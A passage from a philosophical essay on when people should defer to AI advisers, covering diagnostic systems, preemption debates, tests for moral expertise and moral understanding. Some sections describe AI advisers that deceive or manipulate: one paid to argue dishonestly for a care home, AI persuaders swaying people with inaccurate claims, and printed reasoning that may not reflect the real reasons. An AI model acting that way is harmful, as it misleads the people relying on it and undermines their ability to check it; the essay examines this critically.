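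If Chang is right, the perfect adviser could still help a great deal by ruling out the bad options, describing what life would be like under each of the others, and telling the daughter that they are on a par. It might even predict which one she would commit to, but she could believe the prediction without making the commitment. If she cut her hours only because the adviser said she would, she might end up with the life she would have chosen but without the reason that choosing it was supposed to create.

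Other philosophers deny that options can be on a par. Some think that one option is better and the chooser can't tell which. If they are right, a superintelligence could tell her. Being torn feels the same either way, so the daughter can't settle the dispute by examining her feelings, but she could first ask the adviser whether her question has an answer.

By committing herself, the daughter may be able to make caring for her father at home the right life for her, but she cannot make it right to bully him into a care home. When someone else could be wronged, Bostrom's principle and Enoch's duty to reduce moral risk both favour listening to the better judge, most clearly where she needs a forecast or needs to know what her own values imply. Accuracy can justify deferring about the values themselves only if there are correct values to know. If living at home with the risk of a fall is on a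 par, for her father, with living safely among strangers, the adviser has no better answer to give either of them, and he has to make the commitment that settles the question.

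## A machine more accurate than the doctor, and whether its verdict should replace one's own

Whether a hip is broken doesn't depend on which answer anyone commits to. Suppose the father's hip has hurt since his last fall, and a hospital doctor and a diagnostic system both read the X-ray. The doctor knows that the system has the better record. She thinks she can see a fracture, but the system reports none. Bostrom's argument depends on the premise that people should adopt a belief when they know it is more likely to be true than their own. The doctor could accept this and still wonder what to do with her own reading of the X-ray. According to preemption, the system's verdict replaces her reading. According to the total evidence view, she should weigh the verdict, perhaps as a very strong reason, with everything else she knows.

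### Why a better verdict might replace one's own reasons

In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends the preemption thesis, which holds that an authority's belief gives me a reason that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p" rather than simply being added to them (quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the book). She adds that this reason is content-independent, meaning that if the authority had believed the opposite, I would have had reason to believe the opposite. On this view, if the system had reported a fracture, the doctor should have believed there was one. In either case, she should have given her own impression of the X-ray no weight.

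Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, allows that inanimate objects such as GPS systems can be authoritative. Someone who knows better than I do knew it before telling me anything, so their authority does not depend on an intention to tell me. But she thinks trust between two people makes authority stronger, and a GPS system cannot offer that.

Zagzebski modelled her account on that of Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher interested mainly in governments and laws. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, explains Raz's answer that an authority is legitimate only if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its commands than by trying to follow those reasons directly. The commands must also come from the authority's own attempt to weigh those reasons.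 Zagzebski applies a similar test to belief. I am justified in taking a belief on authority if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth and avoid error that way than by working out the answer myself.

Zagzebski's main argument for preemption also comes from Raz. Keren's *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* describes Raz's example of someone deciding whether to sell some shares. All he knows about a financial expert is that she gets such decisions right more often than he does. If he always follows her, he will make mistakes only as often as she does. If he gives his own opinion enough weight that it sometimes overrides hers, he will do better than he would alone but worse than she does.

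An invented example shows how large the loss could be. Suppose half of the patients with sore hips have a fracture, and the doctor reads 70% of the X-rays correctly while the system reads 95% correctly. Suppose also that each is as accurate on broken hips as on sound ones, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree about 32% of the patients. If the doctor always deferred to the system, she would be right 95% of the time. If she followed her own view in a random half of the disagreements, her accuracy would fall to 82.5%.

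### The same verdict with different confidence

A doctor who weighed the evidence properly would not override the system at random. Out of 1,000 patients, the doctor and the system are both right in 665 cases and both wrong in 15. Only the system is right in 285, and only the doctor is right in 35. The system is therefore right in about 89% of the cases where they disagree (285 of 320), and both are right in about 98% of the cases where they agree (665 of 680).

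A doctor who weighs both opinions will therefore side with the system every time, and will be right as often as a preemptionist, who lets the system's verdict replace her own. They differ only in how confident they are. The preemptionist will be 95% confident whatever she saw on the X-ray, while the doctor who weighs both opinions will be 89% confident if she had disagreed with the system and 98% confident if she had agreed. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) objects to preemption especially in cases where the person and the authority already agree. It does seem odd that independently reaching the same diagnosis should not make a doctor more confident.

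Raz's argument therefore counts only against weighing badly. Its conclusion may still be good practical advice, because most people don't know how reliable they are to the nearest ten per cent, and a doctor who trusts her own judgement too much might do better to follow the system without thinking about it.

Which level of confidence is right depends on whether the system's verdict already reflects what the doctor knows. Philosophers who represent beliefs as probabilities have a formal condition for treating a source as an expert about a claim A:

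P(A | the source's probability for A is x) = x

In other words, on learning only that the source gives A a probability of x, I should give it the same probability. If I treat a weather forecaster as an expert and learn that she puts the chance of rain at 70%, I should be 70% confident of rain. This does not yet tell me what to do if I also have evidence of my own, E. Preemption requires a stronger condition:

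P(A | the source's probability for A is x, and E) = x

When this holds, the expert's probability "screens off" my evidence, meaning that once I know the probability, E should make no further difference. Suppose the system puts the chance of a fracture at 5%, and the doctor has noticed a faint line on the X-ray. If the system has already taken proper account of the line, raising the figure would count the line twice. If the system missed the line, and her reading is as independent as the example assumes, she should raise the figure to about 11%. Two readers will often misread the same difficult X-rays, so in a real hospital her reading would probably justify a smaller increase.

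Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, defends preemption by arguing that a layperson who departs from an expert's judgement is most likely being irrational. The expert has typically considered all the layperson's evidence, and more. If the layperson adds her own evidence to the expert's judgement, her conclusion will differ at least slightly from the expert's. She may have counted some evidence twice, weighed it badly, or used evidence that the expert would reject as false or irrelevant. Grundmann applies this argument only where the layperson has no reason to believe that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert has relied on something outside the field, or that the same evidence allows several equally rational answers. If the doctor's errors really are independent of the system's, she is probably noticing something that it misses. Grundmann could then accept the 89% figure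 without giving up preemption.

Keren also believes in preemption but thinks Raz's argument cannot support it. Someone deciding whether to sell shares has only two options, because failing to decide amounts to not selling, but someone forming a belief can also suspend judgement. If the doctor believed a verdict only when she and the system agreed, she would have false beliefs about 15 patients in 1,000 instead of 50. However, she would have no belief about the 320 patients on whom they disagree, and the system is right about 285 of them.

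Zagzebski replies that the authority can also recommend withholding judgement, and that people will do best if they follow this advice too. She concedes that people who hate falsehood more than they love truth may reasonably withhold judgement more often. Her reply works well if the authority knows about the disagreement. If a system has only the X-ray, a doctor's disagreement can't lower its confidence unless she enters her opinion and asks again.

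### Objections to letting a machine replace one's reasons

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Benjamin Lange asks whether preemption is right for what he calls artificial epistemic authorities, AI systems that are better placed than their users to find the truth in some field. He sees its appeal, since such systems don't get tired and may have fewer conflicts of interest than human experts. But he argues that three standard objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is a machine.

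One danger is that people will defer uncritically. Any authority can miss a reason that a layperson has. When a system is opaque and nearly always right, its users may assume that it has already allowed for everything they know. The doctor might suppose that the system has taken the father's pain into account, when it had only a picture of his hip. Grundmann's version of preemption doesn't permit her to ignore the pain in this case, because she has good reason to believe that the system lacks the information. But she may not think of this, which is a serious danger for any hospital that tells its staff to let the system's verdict replace their own.

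Lange also worries about entrenchment, which the philosopher Jennifer Lackey raised as a problem for preemption in general. In one of her examples, a trusted pastor tells his congregation that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces their own reasons, they seem to have no basis for objecting. Lange thinks a corrupt machine would be harder to detect than a corrupt pastor, because it can shape what its users see and shows no hesitation or doubt. Some AI systems now print their reasoning and express uncertainty, but this helps users only if the printed reasons are the ones that produced the answer.

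Preemptionists disagree about how to reply. Zagzebski imagines a physician who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life, and says that such an outrageous judgement can be a reason to stop treating the physician as an authority. Grundmann thinks she cannot say this, because if the patient's own medical opinions have no weight against the prescription, they have none against the physician's authority either. He compares the patient to someone who sees objects that look red and then learns that a red light is shining on them. However often she looks again and sees red, she gains no reason to doubt what she was told about the light.

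According to Grundmann, the patient must rely on reasons from outside medicine. She has never heard of anyone taking so many pills, so most other physicians would presumably reject the prescription. Similarly, the congregation may know that most other people with moral expertise disagree with the pastor. But if the congregation were cut off from all outside information, Grundmann accepts that they should believe him, because a belief can be rational even if it is false.

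This is hard to accept, though Lange's own view may not avoid it either, because people who have grown up under the pastor's influence may have few sound reasons of their own to weigh against his word. Grundmann also has a good argument that finding a verdict outrageous is a poor guide to whether it is wrong. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant chooses one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host opens another door, with no car behind it, and offers to let her switch. Switching raises her chance of winning from one third to two thirds, but on average about 85% of people don't switch, and many find the correct answer absurd. The better an adviser is, the more often its outrageous verdicts will be true, and a perfect adviser's would all be true.

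Lange's remaining objection is that people lose the basis for their own beliefs. If the doctor sets aside her reading of the X-ray and the system doesn't explain its verdict, she has given up her reasons and received none in return. Grundmann, answering a related point from Lackey, says that replaced reasons still exist but can't be used on the question that the authority has answered. The doctor still has her training and could go back to it if the hospital found a fault in the system.

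That leaves her able to believe something else later, but it gives her no understanding now. She can't explain to the father why his hip hurts if it isn't broken, and she may miss a related injury. Still, she can accept the verdict and then study the X-ray to find out why it is right. A preemptionist would object only if she changed her confidence in the verdict because of what she saw.

### When the doctor knows something the machine lacks

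Lange's alternative is a version of the total evidence view, in which the system's output contributes to the user's reasons without replacing them. He turns this into a rule for deciding when to defer. The user should withhold or reconsider deference if:

- the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved itself
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees
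- the user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, she should defer.

The last exception shows how a weaker judge can improve on a stronger one. Suppose the system still judges 95% of all patients correctly, but in 10% of cases the doctor knows something it lacks. For example, the father cries out when she gently turns his leg, and she knows that some hip fractures don't show up on an X-ray. In these cases she is right 99% of the time and the system only 60%. In the other 90% of cases, the doctor is right only 70% of the time, and the system must be right about 98.9% of the time to reach 95% overall.

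| What the doctor does | Calculation | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the system | 0.10 × 60% + 0.90 × 98.9% | 95% |
| Overrides it only where she has extra information | 0.10 × 99% + 0.90 × 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Also overrides it in a further 20% of cases | 0.10 × 99% + 0.20 × 70% + 0.70 × 98.9% | 93.1% |

If the doctor overrides the system in the right tenth of cases, she removes more than three quarters of its errors. She loses that benefit once her unjustified overrides reach about 13.5% of all cases. If she becomes too confident and overrides the system in a further fifth of cases, she does worse than if she had never overridden it.

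The value of her judgement therefore depends on whether she can tell the two kinds of case apart. This is harder than Lange's rule suggests, because a doctor who dislikes a verdict can nearly always find something the system plausibly did not consider, such as the patient's posture or her own long experience. A hospital could help by recording how often each doctor's overrides turn out to be right, and for what reasons. The doctor could also, as Lange suggests, ask the system to reassess the case with the missing fact included. If the system can use the fact properly, she no longer has a reason to override it. A perfect adviser could use anything she could describe, so she would have an advantage only where she knew something she hadn't yet told it or couldn't put into words.

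Lange's view and Grundmann's are quite close in practice. On both, the doctor may act on the father's cry of pain but should normally accept the system's reading of the picture. They differ about ordinary cases, where none of the exceptions applies. If the system's verdict is only one of the doctor's reasons, her own reading should still make her a little more or less confident, whereas for Grundmann it should make no difference. But Lange tells the doctor to defer in these cases, which makes his rule look more like preemption with exceptions than a weighing of all the evidence.

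One of the three advantages Lange claims for his view is that it would help experts keep their skills, because they must stay alert for exceptions. This is only partly convincing. A doctor who defers nine times out of ten gets less practice than one who makes every diagnosis herself, and looking for exceptions is a different task from reading an X-ray. We would need studies of clinicians, rather than a theory of evidence, to find out whether she would lose her skill.

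He also says his view supports human control of AI for reasons of accuracy, apart from moral reasons such as accountability. The figures above support him, since a well-informed doctor raises accuracy by almost four percentage points. But this argument would weaken as systems gained access to more of what doctors know, and accuracy would instead count against human control if doctors overrode the systems too often.

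Finally, Lange says his view explains why people can reasonably distrust an AI system with a poor record or opaque training data. That is true, but a preemptionist can say the same, because a system without a good record is not an authority. Lange thinks few current AI systems would qualify as authorities. The best candidates are narrow systems, such as medical imaging tools that have gone through rigorous clinical tests and that doctors can second-guess when a result looks odd.

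### From what is the case to what to do

The doctor has to decide what to do about the father's hip as well as what to believe about it. Suppose she can order a further scan, and that missing a fracture would be twelve times as bad as doing a needless scan. She should order the scan if the chance of a fracture is greater than 1 in 13, or about 7.7%. In the original example, where the system found no fracture and she thought there was one, a preemptionist would put the chance at 5% and send the father back to the ward. A doctor who also weighed her own opinion would put it at 11% and order the scan. The father's treatment therefore differs, even though both doctors believe his hip is probably sound.

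As Keren points out, Raz's argument about the shares assumes that the two possible mistakes are about equally bad. Grundmann recognises that a single expert's word may be enough to justify a belief but not to justify acting on it when a great deal is at stake. He thinks the patient should then consult other physicians. He adds that this applies to ordinary prescriptions as much as to outrageous ones, so it gives patients no special reason to reject advice that sounds wrong.

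In another way, deferring in action is easier to justify than deferring in belief. Keren describes a confused student, Al, who knows he will probably get a certain question wrong. Sue, a second-year student, will probably get it wrong too, but is slightly less likely to. Keren says this does not justify Al in believing what Sue believes. He should admit that he doesn't know. But if Al had to act on one answer or the other, and had nobody better to ask, he would do best to act on Sue's. The daughter also has to act on one answer or the other, because her father must go either home or somewhere else. An adviser only a little more reliable than she is might therefore give her good reason to act on its advice, even while she remained unsure whether it was right.

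Practical authorities can also create new reasons, which authorities on matters of fact cannot do. A law requiring everyone to drive on the left gives people a reason to do so that they didn't have before. An expert's testimony, Keren says, can only pass on good reasons that the expert already has. An AI adviser is like the expert, because it gives advice and has no right to issue commands. "He should move" is good advice only if there were already good reasons for the father to move. His daughter can sensibly ask what those reasons are, whereas it would be pointless for a driver to ask what was so good about the left before the law was passed.

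Raz also requires an authority to weigh the reasons that apply to the people it directs, so an adviser that recommended the move because the hospital needed the bed would have no authority over the father, however accurate its forecasts. The father also knows some of these reasons in a way that nobody else does. Grundmann imagines a physician who scans a patient's brain and tells her that she is not in pain, although she feels terrible pain. She can reject this because she knows about her pain by feeling it and the physician does not. The father has a similar but weaker advantage when he says how much he would hate to live among strangers. He knows how the idea makes him feel today, but a good adviser might be better at predicting how he will feel in six months.

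Raz also holds that authority is legitimate only where acting on the right reasons matters more than deciding for oneself, a condition that has no counterpart in the case of the X-ray. Kirby explains that, for Raz, people partly create what is valuable in their own lives through the projects, commitments and relationships they choose. They can therefore have a reason to decide for themselves even if they would otherwise do better by following someone else.

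No one has a reason of this kind to work out for himself whether his hip is broken, and the father loses nothing by letting the system's verdict replace his own opinion. He does have such a reason in deciding where to spend the rest of his life. His daughter has much less of one in deciding how hard to press him, because she would mostly be shaping his life rather than her own. If she thinks the adviser is wrong about him, she needs something like the doctor's reason for overriding the system: a fact about her father that the adviser lacks, and some evidence that she has been right about such facts before.

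## Trusting an AI on ethics and philosophy because it is right elsewhere

A hospital can find out that its diagnostic system reads X-rays better than its doctors do, because missed fractures usually come to light. The daughter has no similar record of how well an adviser judges what she owes her father. If he moves and settles in well, she learns that a forecast was right, but not whether his safety mattered more than his wish to stay at home. Bostrom's principle of deferring to the better judge helps her only if she can find out who the better judge is.

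### How a novice can recognise an expert

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman's *Experts* (2001) takes up the same problem for a novice who must choose between two disagreeing experts without time to become one herself. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, ratings and credentials, signs of interest or bias, and past track records.

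A novice can't easily use the experts' arguments, because she usually can't check their premises or judge how strongly they support the conclusion. Goldman thinks the novice can still learn something by watching the debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, the first probably knows more. Quick, smooth replies are much weaker evidence, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. They are even weaker evidence when they come from an AI that answers almost everything fluently within seconds.

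An adviser's interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The daughter can ask who pays for her adviser, but she will find it harder to detect a bias that a whole field shares.

Nor can she simply count experts. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, a thousand of them add nothing to his word. Goldman shows that the agreement of a second expert, Y, with a first, X, supports a claim H only if

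P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

In other words, Y must be more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. Suppose the daughter is undecided about a claim, and each of two advisers accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If one adviser endorses the claim, she should be 80% confident of it. Her confidence should rise to about 94% if the other adviser independently agrees, but stay at 80% if the other only copies the first. AI models that learned from much the same human writing probably fall between these two cases.

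Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise, because a claim that only experts can assess today may be one that anybody can check later. His example is a prediction that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Most people can't tell now whether this is true, but anyone there on the day will be able to. A person who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that others don't, and novices can see this without learning any astronomy. However, no later event will show everyone whether a daughter was right to put safety first.

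### Checking a moral adviser's record

It seems that the daughter can confirm that an adviser has been right about moral questions only if she already knows the answers, in which case she doesn't need the adviser. One of Howell's replies is that a person may judge well about some values and badly about others. For example, the daughter might be confident about honesty and promises, find that the adviser is always right about them, and then trust it on a conflict between safety and independence. Another is that she could learn of its reliability from other people, as most people do with scientists.

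Howell adds that the same difficulty arises in the most advanced parts of science, where only a handful of specialists can assess one another's records and everyone else defers to them without complaint. He also doubts that people must establish a source's reliability before they can learn from it. People usually believe strangers who give them directions, for example. If they had to establish reliability first, they would need another reliable source to do so, and so on without end.

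These replies show, as Howell intends, that the problem of track records can't fully explain why moral deference seems worse than other kinds. They help the daughter less. Someone who follows a stranger's directions will soon know if they were wrong, but she may not find out whether moral advice was. People who vouch for a moral adviser may only be reporting that they agree with it, without anything like a scientist's successful experiments to point to. Howell's suggestion of testing the adviser on values she already understands is the most useful to her, though she would have to assume that an adviser who is right about promises is also right about harder questions.

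### Testing on questions with checkable answers

A proposal for superintelligence depends on a much bigger assumption of the same kind. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, describes what the post calls the Carl plan, after Carl Shulman, who proposed it:

1. Build several superintelligences that reason in different ways. One might give great weight to intuitions, for example, while another prefers simple theories even if they fit the data less closely.
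2. Ask them questions whose answers people can check, in mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting.
3. See which ways of reasoning do best.
4. Put philosophical questions to the superintelligences that reason in those ways, and trust their answers.

People could also combine the views of several successful superintelligences, so that the quirks of any one would matter less.

The plan assumes that whatever makes a reasoner good at questions with checkable answers also makes it good at other questions. Bentham's Bulldog supports this by comparing AIs with people. People know many things they can't check directly, such as that stars continue to exist after moving beyond the visible universe. Evolution made people clever because cleverness helped them reproduce, and some ability at philosophy came with it, even though evolution did not select for true philosophical beliefs. Bentham's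 Bulldog gives about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions, and thinks that even AIs that failed would probably get closer than people do.

The post also raises the main objection, which is that good reasoning in science may mostly mean finding simple theories that fit the data, whereas good moral reasoning may depend on starting with the right intuitions. A reasoner that started with the wrong ones could make its beliefs consistent and still be wrong. For example, an AI that could not feel pain might fail to see what is bad about it. Bentham's Bulldog replies that AIs pick up many human intuitions from the writing they learn from, and that if moral insight requires consciousness, people should build conscious AIs to do the moral thinking.

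Further tests of the same kind would not answer the objection. Suppose the daughter thinks two possibilities are equally likely. Her adviser may answer 90% of both checkable questions and yes-or-no moral questions correctly, or it may answer 90% of checkable questions correctly but only half of the moral ones. She would expect the same score on checkable questions in either case, so however many of them it answers, she should expect it to be right on 70% of moral questions. That may still be better than she could do herself, which is all Bostrom's principle requires. But the 70% depends on her initial guess that the two possibilities are equally likely, and she cannot use the adviser's record to check that guess.

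Bentham's Bulldog thinks the plan gives people about as much assurance of right answers as they can get. In the comments on Forethought's website, one reader objects that people can do more than extrapolate from a score. They can consider how the two kinds of question differ and allow for the difference, and they can ask whether the AI's basic rules of reasoning are plausible in themselves. In reply, a commenter who is apparently Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the plan should also include philosophical cases where people are confident of the answer.

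Such cases would help a great deal in the daughter's example. If the adviser answered ten clear moral questions correctly, the probability that it was a good judge of everything would rise from 50% to about 99.7%. However, Howell observes that almost nobody thinks it acceptable to torture people for fun, and an AI could learn this from human writing without any moral judgement of its own. This third kind of adviser would pass every test on clear cases but be no better than a coin toss on the disputed questions, which are the ones people need help with. A better test would use questions that nobody has written about but that people feel sure how to answer once they think them through.

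Another commenter predicts that a superintelligence will deny that there are objective moral truths, and that philosophers who believe in them will reject its answer. If people intend to reject any verdict they strongly dislike, the tests have not led them to defer. To accept every verdict, they would need to be very sure that success in physics carries over to ethics.

Bentham's Bulldog suggests another method, in which human philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, whatever conclusions they reach, until some AIs become better philosophers than their graders. Those AIs would then grade the next generation, and so on. The method works only if people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce, as many readers can see how good the moral philosopher Derek Parfit was without being able to match him. One commenter doubts that people generally have this ability. The human graders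 would also need to tell good reasoning from reasoning that merely convinces them.

### True beliefs, honesty and persuasiveness

A good adviser needs true beliefs and must report them honestly. Neither quality guarantees that it will be persuasive, and an adviser can be persuasive without either. An adviser might know that the father would be better off at home but argue brilliantly for a care home because the company that owns it pays for the advice. Another might sincerely but wrongly believe that he should move, and argue just as well. A third might be right and honest but explain itself so badly that the daughter ignores it.

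Tests on checkable questions measure true belief and honesty together, since a lie and a mistake both produce a wrong answer. They are better evidence of knowledge than of honesty, because a dishonest adviser has the most reason to tell the truth when people can catch it lying. Howell treats manipulation as a side issue. He imagines a brain scan that shows what an adviser really thinks, and says that adopting the adviser's moral belief would still seem problematic. The daughter has no such scan, so she has to worry about being misled as well as deferring.

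*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives strong reasons not to treat being convinced as a sign that the adviser is right. The researchers ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which, and then rated it again.

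The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours on average, and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. Compared with a chat about something non-political, they moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than that. In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI by 21.3 pence.

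The AI's advantage seems to have come from supplying more information. Its messages averaged 294 words and took less than a second to write, whereas the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of factual claims in a conversation closely predicted how far opinions moved, and did so better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

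Being convinced, like a second expert's agreement, is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true. In these conversations, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. If the daughter's adviser is like these systems, she should not become more confident just because she finds its case overwhelming. She has to check at least some of its claims.

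The daughter may be better placed than the participants were. The researchers had told the AI to persuade, whereas an honest adviser would not try to persuade for its own sake, and the participants were discussing public policy with a stranger. The AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, and the daughter knows a lot about her father. The AI's influence also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months. However, a family may have to choose a care home within days, before the effect of a persuasive conversation wears off.

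### When people cannot follow the reasons

People may be unable to check a superintelligent adviser's reasons if it thinks in ways they can't follow. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer argues that such a system would be hard to instruct sensibly even if it always obeyed. It would probably have options that no human had thought of, and human concepts might fit them badly. Nobody can give an example of an option beyond human imagination, so Conitzer illustrates the problem with fictional memoirs of humans who serve ants.

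In one memoir, the humans get great satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten a colony, so they breed anteaters on huge farms and release them beside the ants. The ants could not have foreseen this, because they have no concept of a farm. In another memoir, the humans are only allowed to give the ants information. They tell the ants where to find food, but they can't explain infectious disease, and a fungus kills many of the ants. Other humans are allowed to act for the ants, but only in ways that ants could recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony, but they aren't allowed to use an antifungal treatment, and the colonies collapse.

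The ants might do better to let the humans work out what ants would want if they understood everything humans understand. Conitzer imagines a council deciding whether ants would want to travel at close to the speed of light. He doubts that the question has an answer, because an ant that could understand it would no longer be much like an ant. This is also a problem for coherent extrapolated volition, which relies on what idealised versions of people would want. The more these idealised people differ from real ones, the less obvious it is that their wishes should count as ours.

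Conitzer concludes that the ants have no completely satisfactory way of instructing the humans. He grants that this would change if a superintelligence were only somewhat cleverer than the best human minds, since people could then follow its reasons with enough help. He doubts this, partly because physicists still have little intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century. He also thinks people might feel more comfortable leaving matters to a superintelligence if there are moral facts for it to discover, provided they want what is right even when it is bad for them.

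His argument is stronger when applied to the future of humanity than to the father's future. The daughter understands the difference between living at home and in a care home, and she could probably follow most of the reasons that bear on the choice. She would be in the ants' position if the adviser recommended something she could not understand and told her only that she would approve if she were far more intelligent. Her own judgement would then not help her decide whether to believe the adviser.

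### Should AI be wise?

Some writers on AI safety forums favour AI that is smart but not wise, so that people can check its reasoning. Such a system might calculate the risk of a fall, compare care homes and find contradictions in the daughter's thinking, but leave the final judgement to her. This is attractive if wisdom is partly what Aristotle called an eye for what is right, which people acquire through long experience and often can't put into words. A wise AI might then be hardest to check on the questions where people most wanted its advice.

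Those who want wise AI reply that cleverness without wisdom is dangerous. A wise adviser would recognise the limits of its knowledge, consider other people's points of view, and notice when its usual methods did not suit the case. This should make it safer in unfamiliar situations. It should also explain itself better, which would make it easier to correct. An adviser that was only clever might work out the safest place for the father to live without asking whether he wanted safety most.

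Bentham's Bulldog also favours wise AI because the alternative is flawed human judgement. Even if future systems never solved the deepest problems of philosophy, they might reason like extremely sharp philosophers and make sensible, level-headed decisions. Conitzer's example of the forbidden antifungal also shows what people might lose by allowing only actions they can understand.

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because people can check some parts of wisdom without knowing the answers to moral questions. They can record whether an adviser that claims to be 70% sure is right about 70% of the time. They can also see whether it asks what the father wants before recommending anything, and whether it changes its advice when it learns something relevant. An adviser could pass all these tests and still have the wrong values, so passing them doesn't justify accepting a new value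 on its word. But it would give the daughter a reason to prefer that adviser to one that never asked what the father wants.

Current systems are far from the perfect adviser. Bentham's Bulldog rates current models' philosophical answers above those of most undergraduates but below those of doctoral students. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders, while others made far less accurate ones. A daughter who consults one of these systems should ask for its reasons and check as many as she can, especially if she finds them convincing.

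## A perfectly reliable moral advice app, and what its user would lack

Suppose people had solved the problem of testing moral advisers, and anyone could carry a reliable one on a phone. Howell imagines such an app, called Google Morals. He uses Google Maps to get around New York and sees nothing wrong with depending on it. With Google Morals, he could ask whether the pleasure of a steak outweighs the suffering of an animal and get the answer at once. Many people, including Howell, feel that something would be wrong with using the app, but it is not obvious what that would be if its answers are always true.

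Howell's example of a user is Gary, who wants to do the right thing but doesn't trust his own sense of what that is. Gary lacks the skill and patience to study moral theory, and fears he would make a subtle mistake if he tried. So whenever he comes to a moral question, he looks up the answer and acts on it. He can't leave everything to the app, because he has to notice a moral question before he can ask it. For example, a son might talk to the nurse as if his father weren't in the room. If he doesn't notice that this humiliates his father, he won't think to ask the app about it. Howell therefore imagines that Gary defers as much as anyone could.

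Howell concedes to Gary's defenders that normal adults should defer in dire emergencies, that sociopaths should often defer, and that young children must defer to become moral agents at all. He adds that even in ordinary life, an adult who can't find the answer another way without substantial drawbacks should perhaps almost always defer, since otherwise he is likely to do something wrong. Howell compares this to using a flathead screwdriver, which is the right choice when a Phillips would be better but isn't available. He claims only that, other things being equal, it is better to reach the same moral knowledge without deferring. He therefore looks for a defect in Gary rather than criticising Gary's decision to use the app.

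### Eleanor and moral understanding

Perhaps Gary knows what is right but does not understand why. The philosopher Alison Hills developed this answer in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). In her best-known example, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but has recently realised that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable. The friend tells her eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it.

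If the friend is right, Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. But she could not say why, or whether the same goes for wearing leather. Hills thinks she lacks moral understanding, which is a grasp of the reasons why a moral claim is true. Hills explains this grasp as a set of six abilities. Suppose, for the sake of the example, that eating meat is wrong because it makes animals suffer for a minor pleasure. If Eleanor understood this, she could:

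- follow someone else's explanation of why eating meat is wrong
- explain it in her own words
- conclude that eating meat is wrong when she learns how much the animals suffer
- draw the right conclusion about a similar case, such as fur, from a similar reason
- give the right reason when someone tells her that eating meat is wrong
- give the right reason when someone tells her that a similar practice is wrong.

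Like knowledge, understanding requires truth, so nobody can understand why eating meat is wrong if it isn't. In her survey *Moral Testimony* (2013), Hills compares understanding to practical know-how. People usually can't learn to ride a bike from an explanation, and they likewise need practice to acquire the abilities she lists.

Hills gives several reasons why understanding matters. One is that it helps people judge new cases correctly. This matters less for Gary, who can look up each new case. Her other reasons apply whether or not he has the app with him.

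Hills argues that moral understanding makes actions morally worthy, meaning that people do the right thing for the right reasons. Kant contrasted two shopkeepers who give their customers the correct change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Hills adds a third, who does so only because someone told him it was right. He may be well motivated, but he doesn't choose the act for the reasons that make it right, so Hills thinks it is right but not morally worthy. She also believes that virtuous people typically use moral understanding to make their judgements. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes a contrast between a virtuous person, who is "her own moral compass", and people who, like Gary, merely have access to one, even an excellent one.

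Hills thinks this problem remains even when the adviser is reliable. Suppose a tax expert says how much a sales tax increase would raise. Hills (2015), in *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*, says that a listener can check her credentials and then believe her. If she says the increase would be morally wrong, the listener should hear her arguments but make up his own mind, if he can do so properly. Her verdict alone is "the wrong kind of reason" for a moral judgement.

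This still allows some people who can't judge well to defer. In her survey, Hills compares them to people who drink too much. A temperate person would have one glass of wine. Some intemperate people should try to do the same, but others would fail and should not try. Likewise, some people should practise making moral judgements, while others would do better to find a good adviser and do what they are told.

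### Whether moral testimony is the problem

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that there is nothing wrong with taking moral beliefs from other people. In one of Sliwa's examples, a couple planning their wedding wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more. Because they would benefit if it were fair, they have good reason to trust a friend's judgement more than their own. If they kept thinking about it after the friend answered, they might only talk themselves out of good advice. Sliwa adds that some people are better at drawing certain moral distinctions. Someone who grew up with many siblings may be quicker to see unfairness, much as an experienced doctor is quicker to see what matters in an X-ray.

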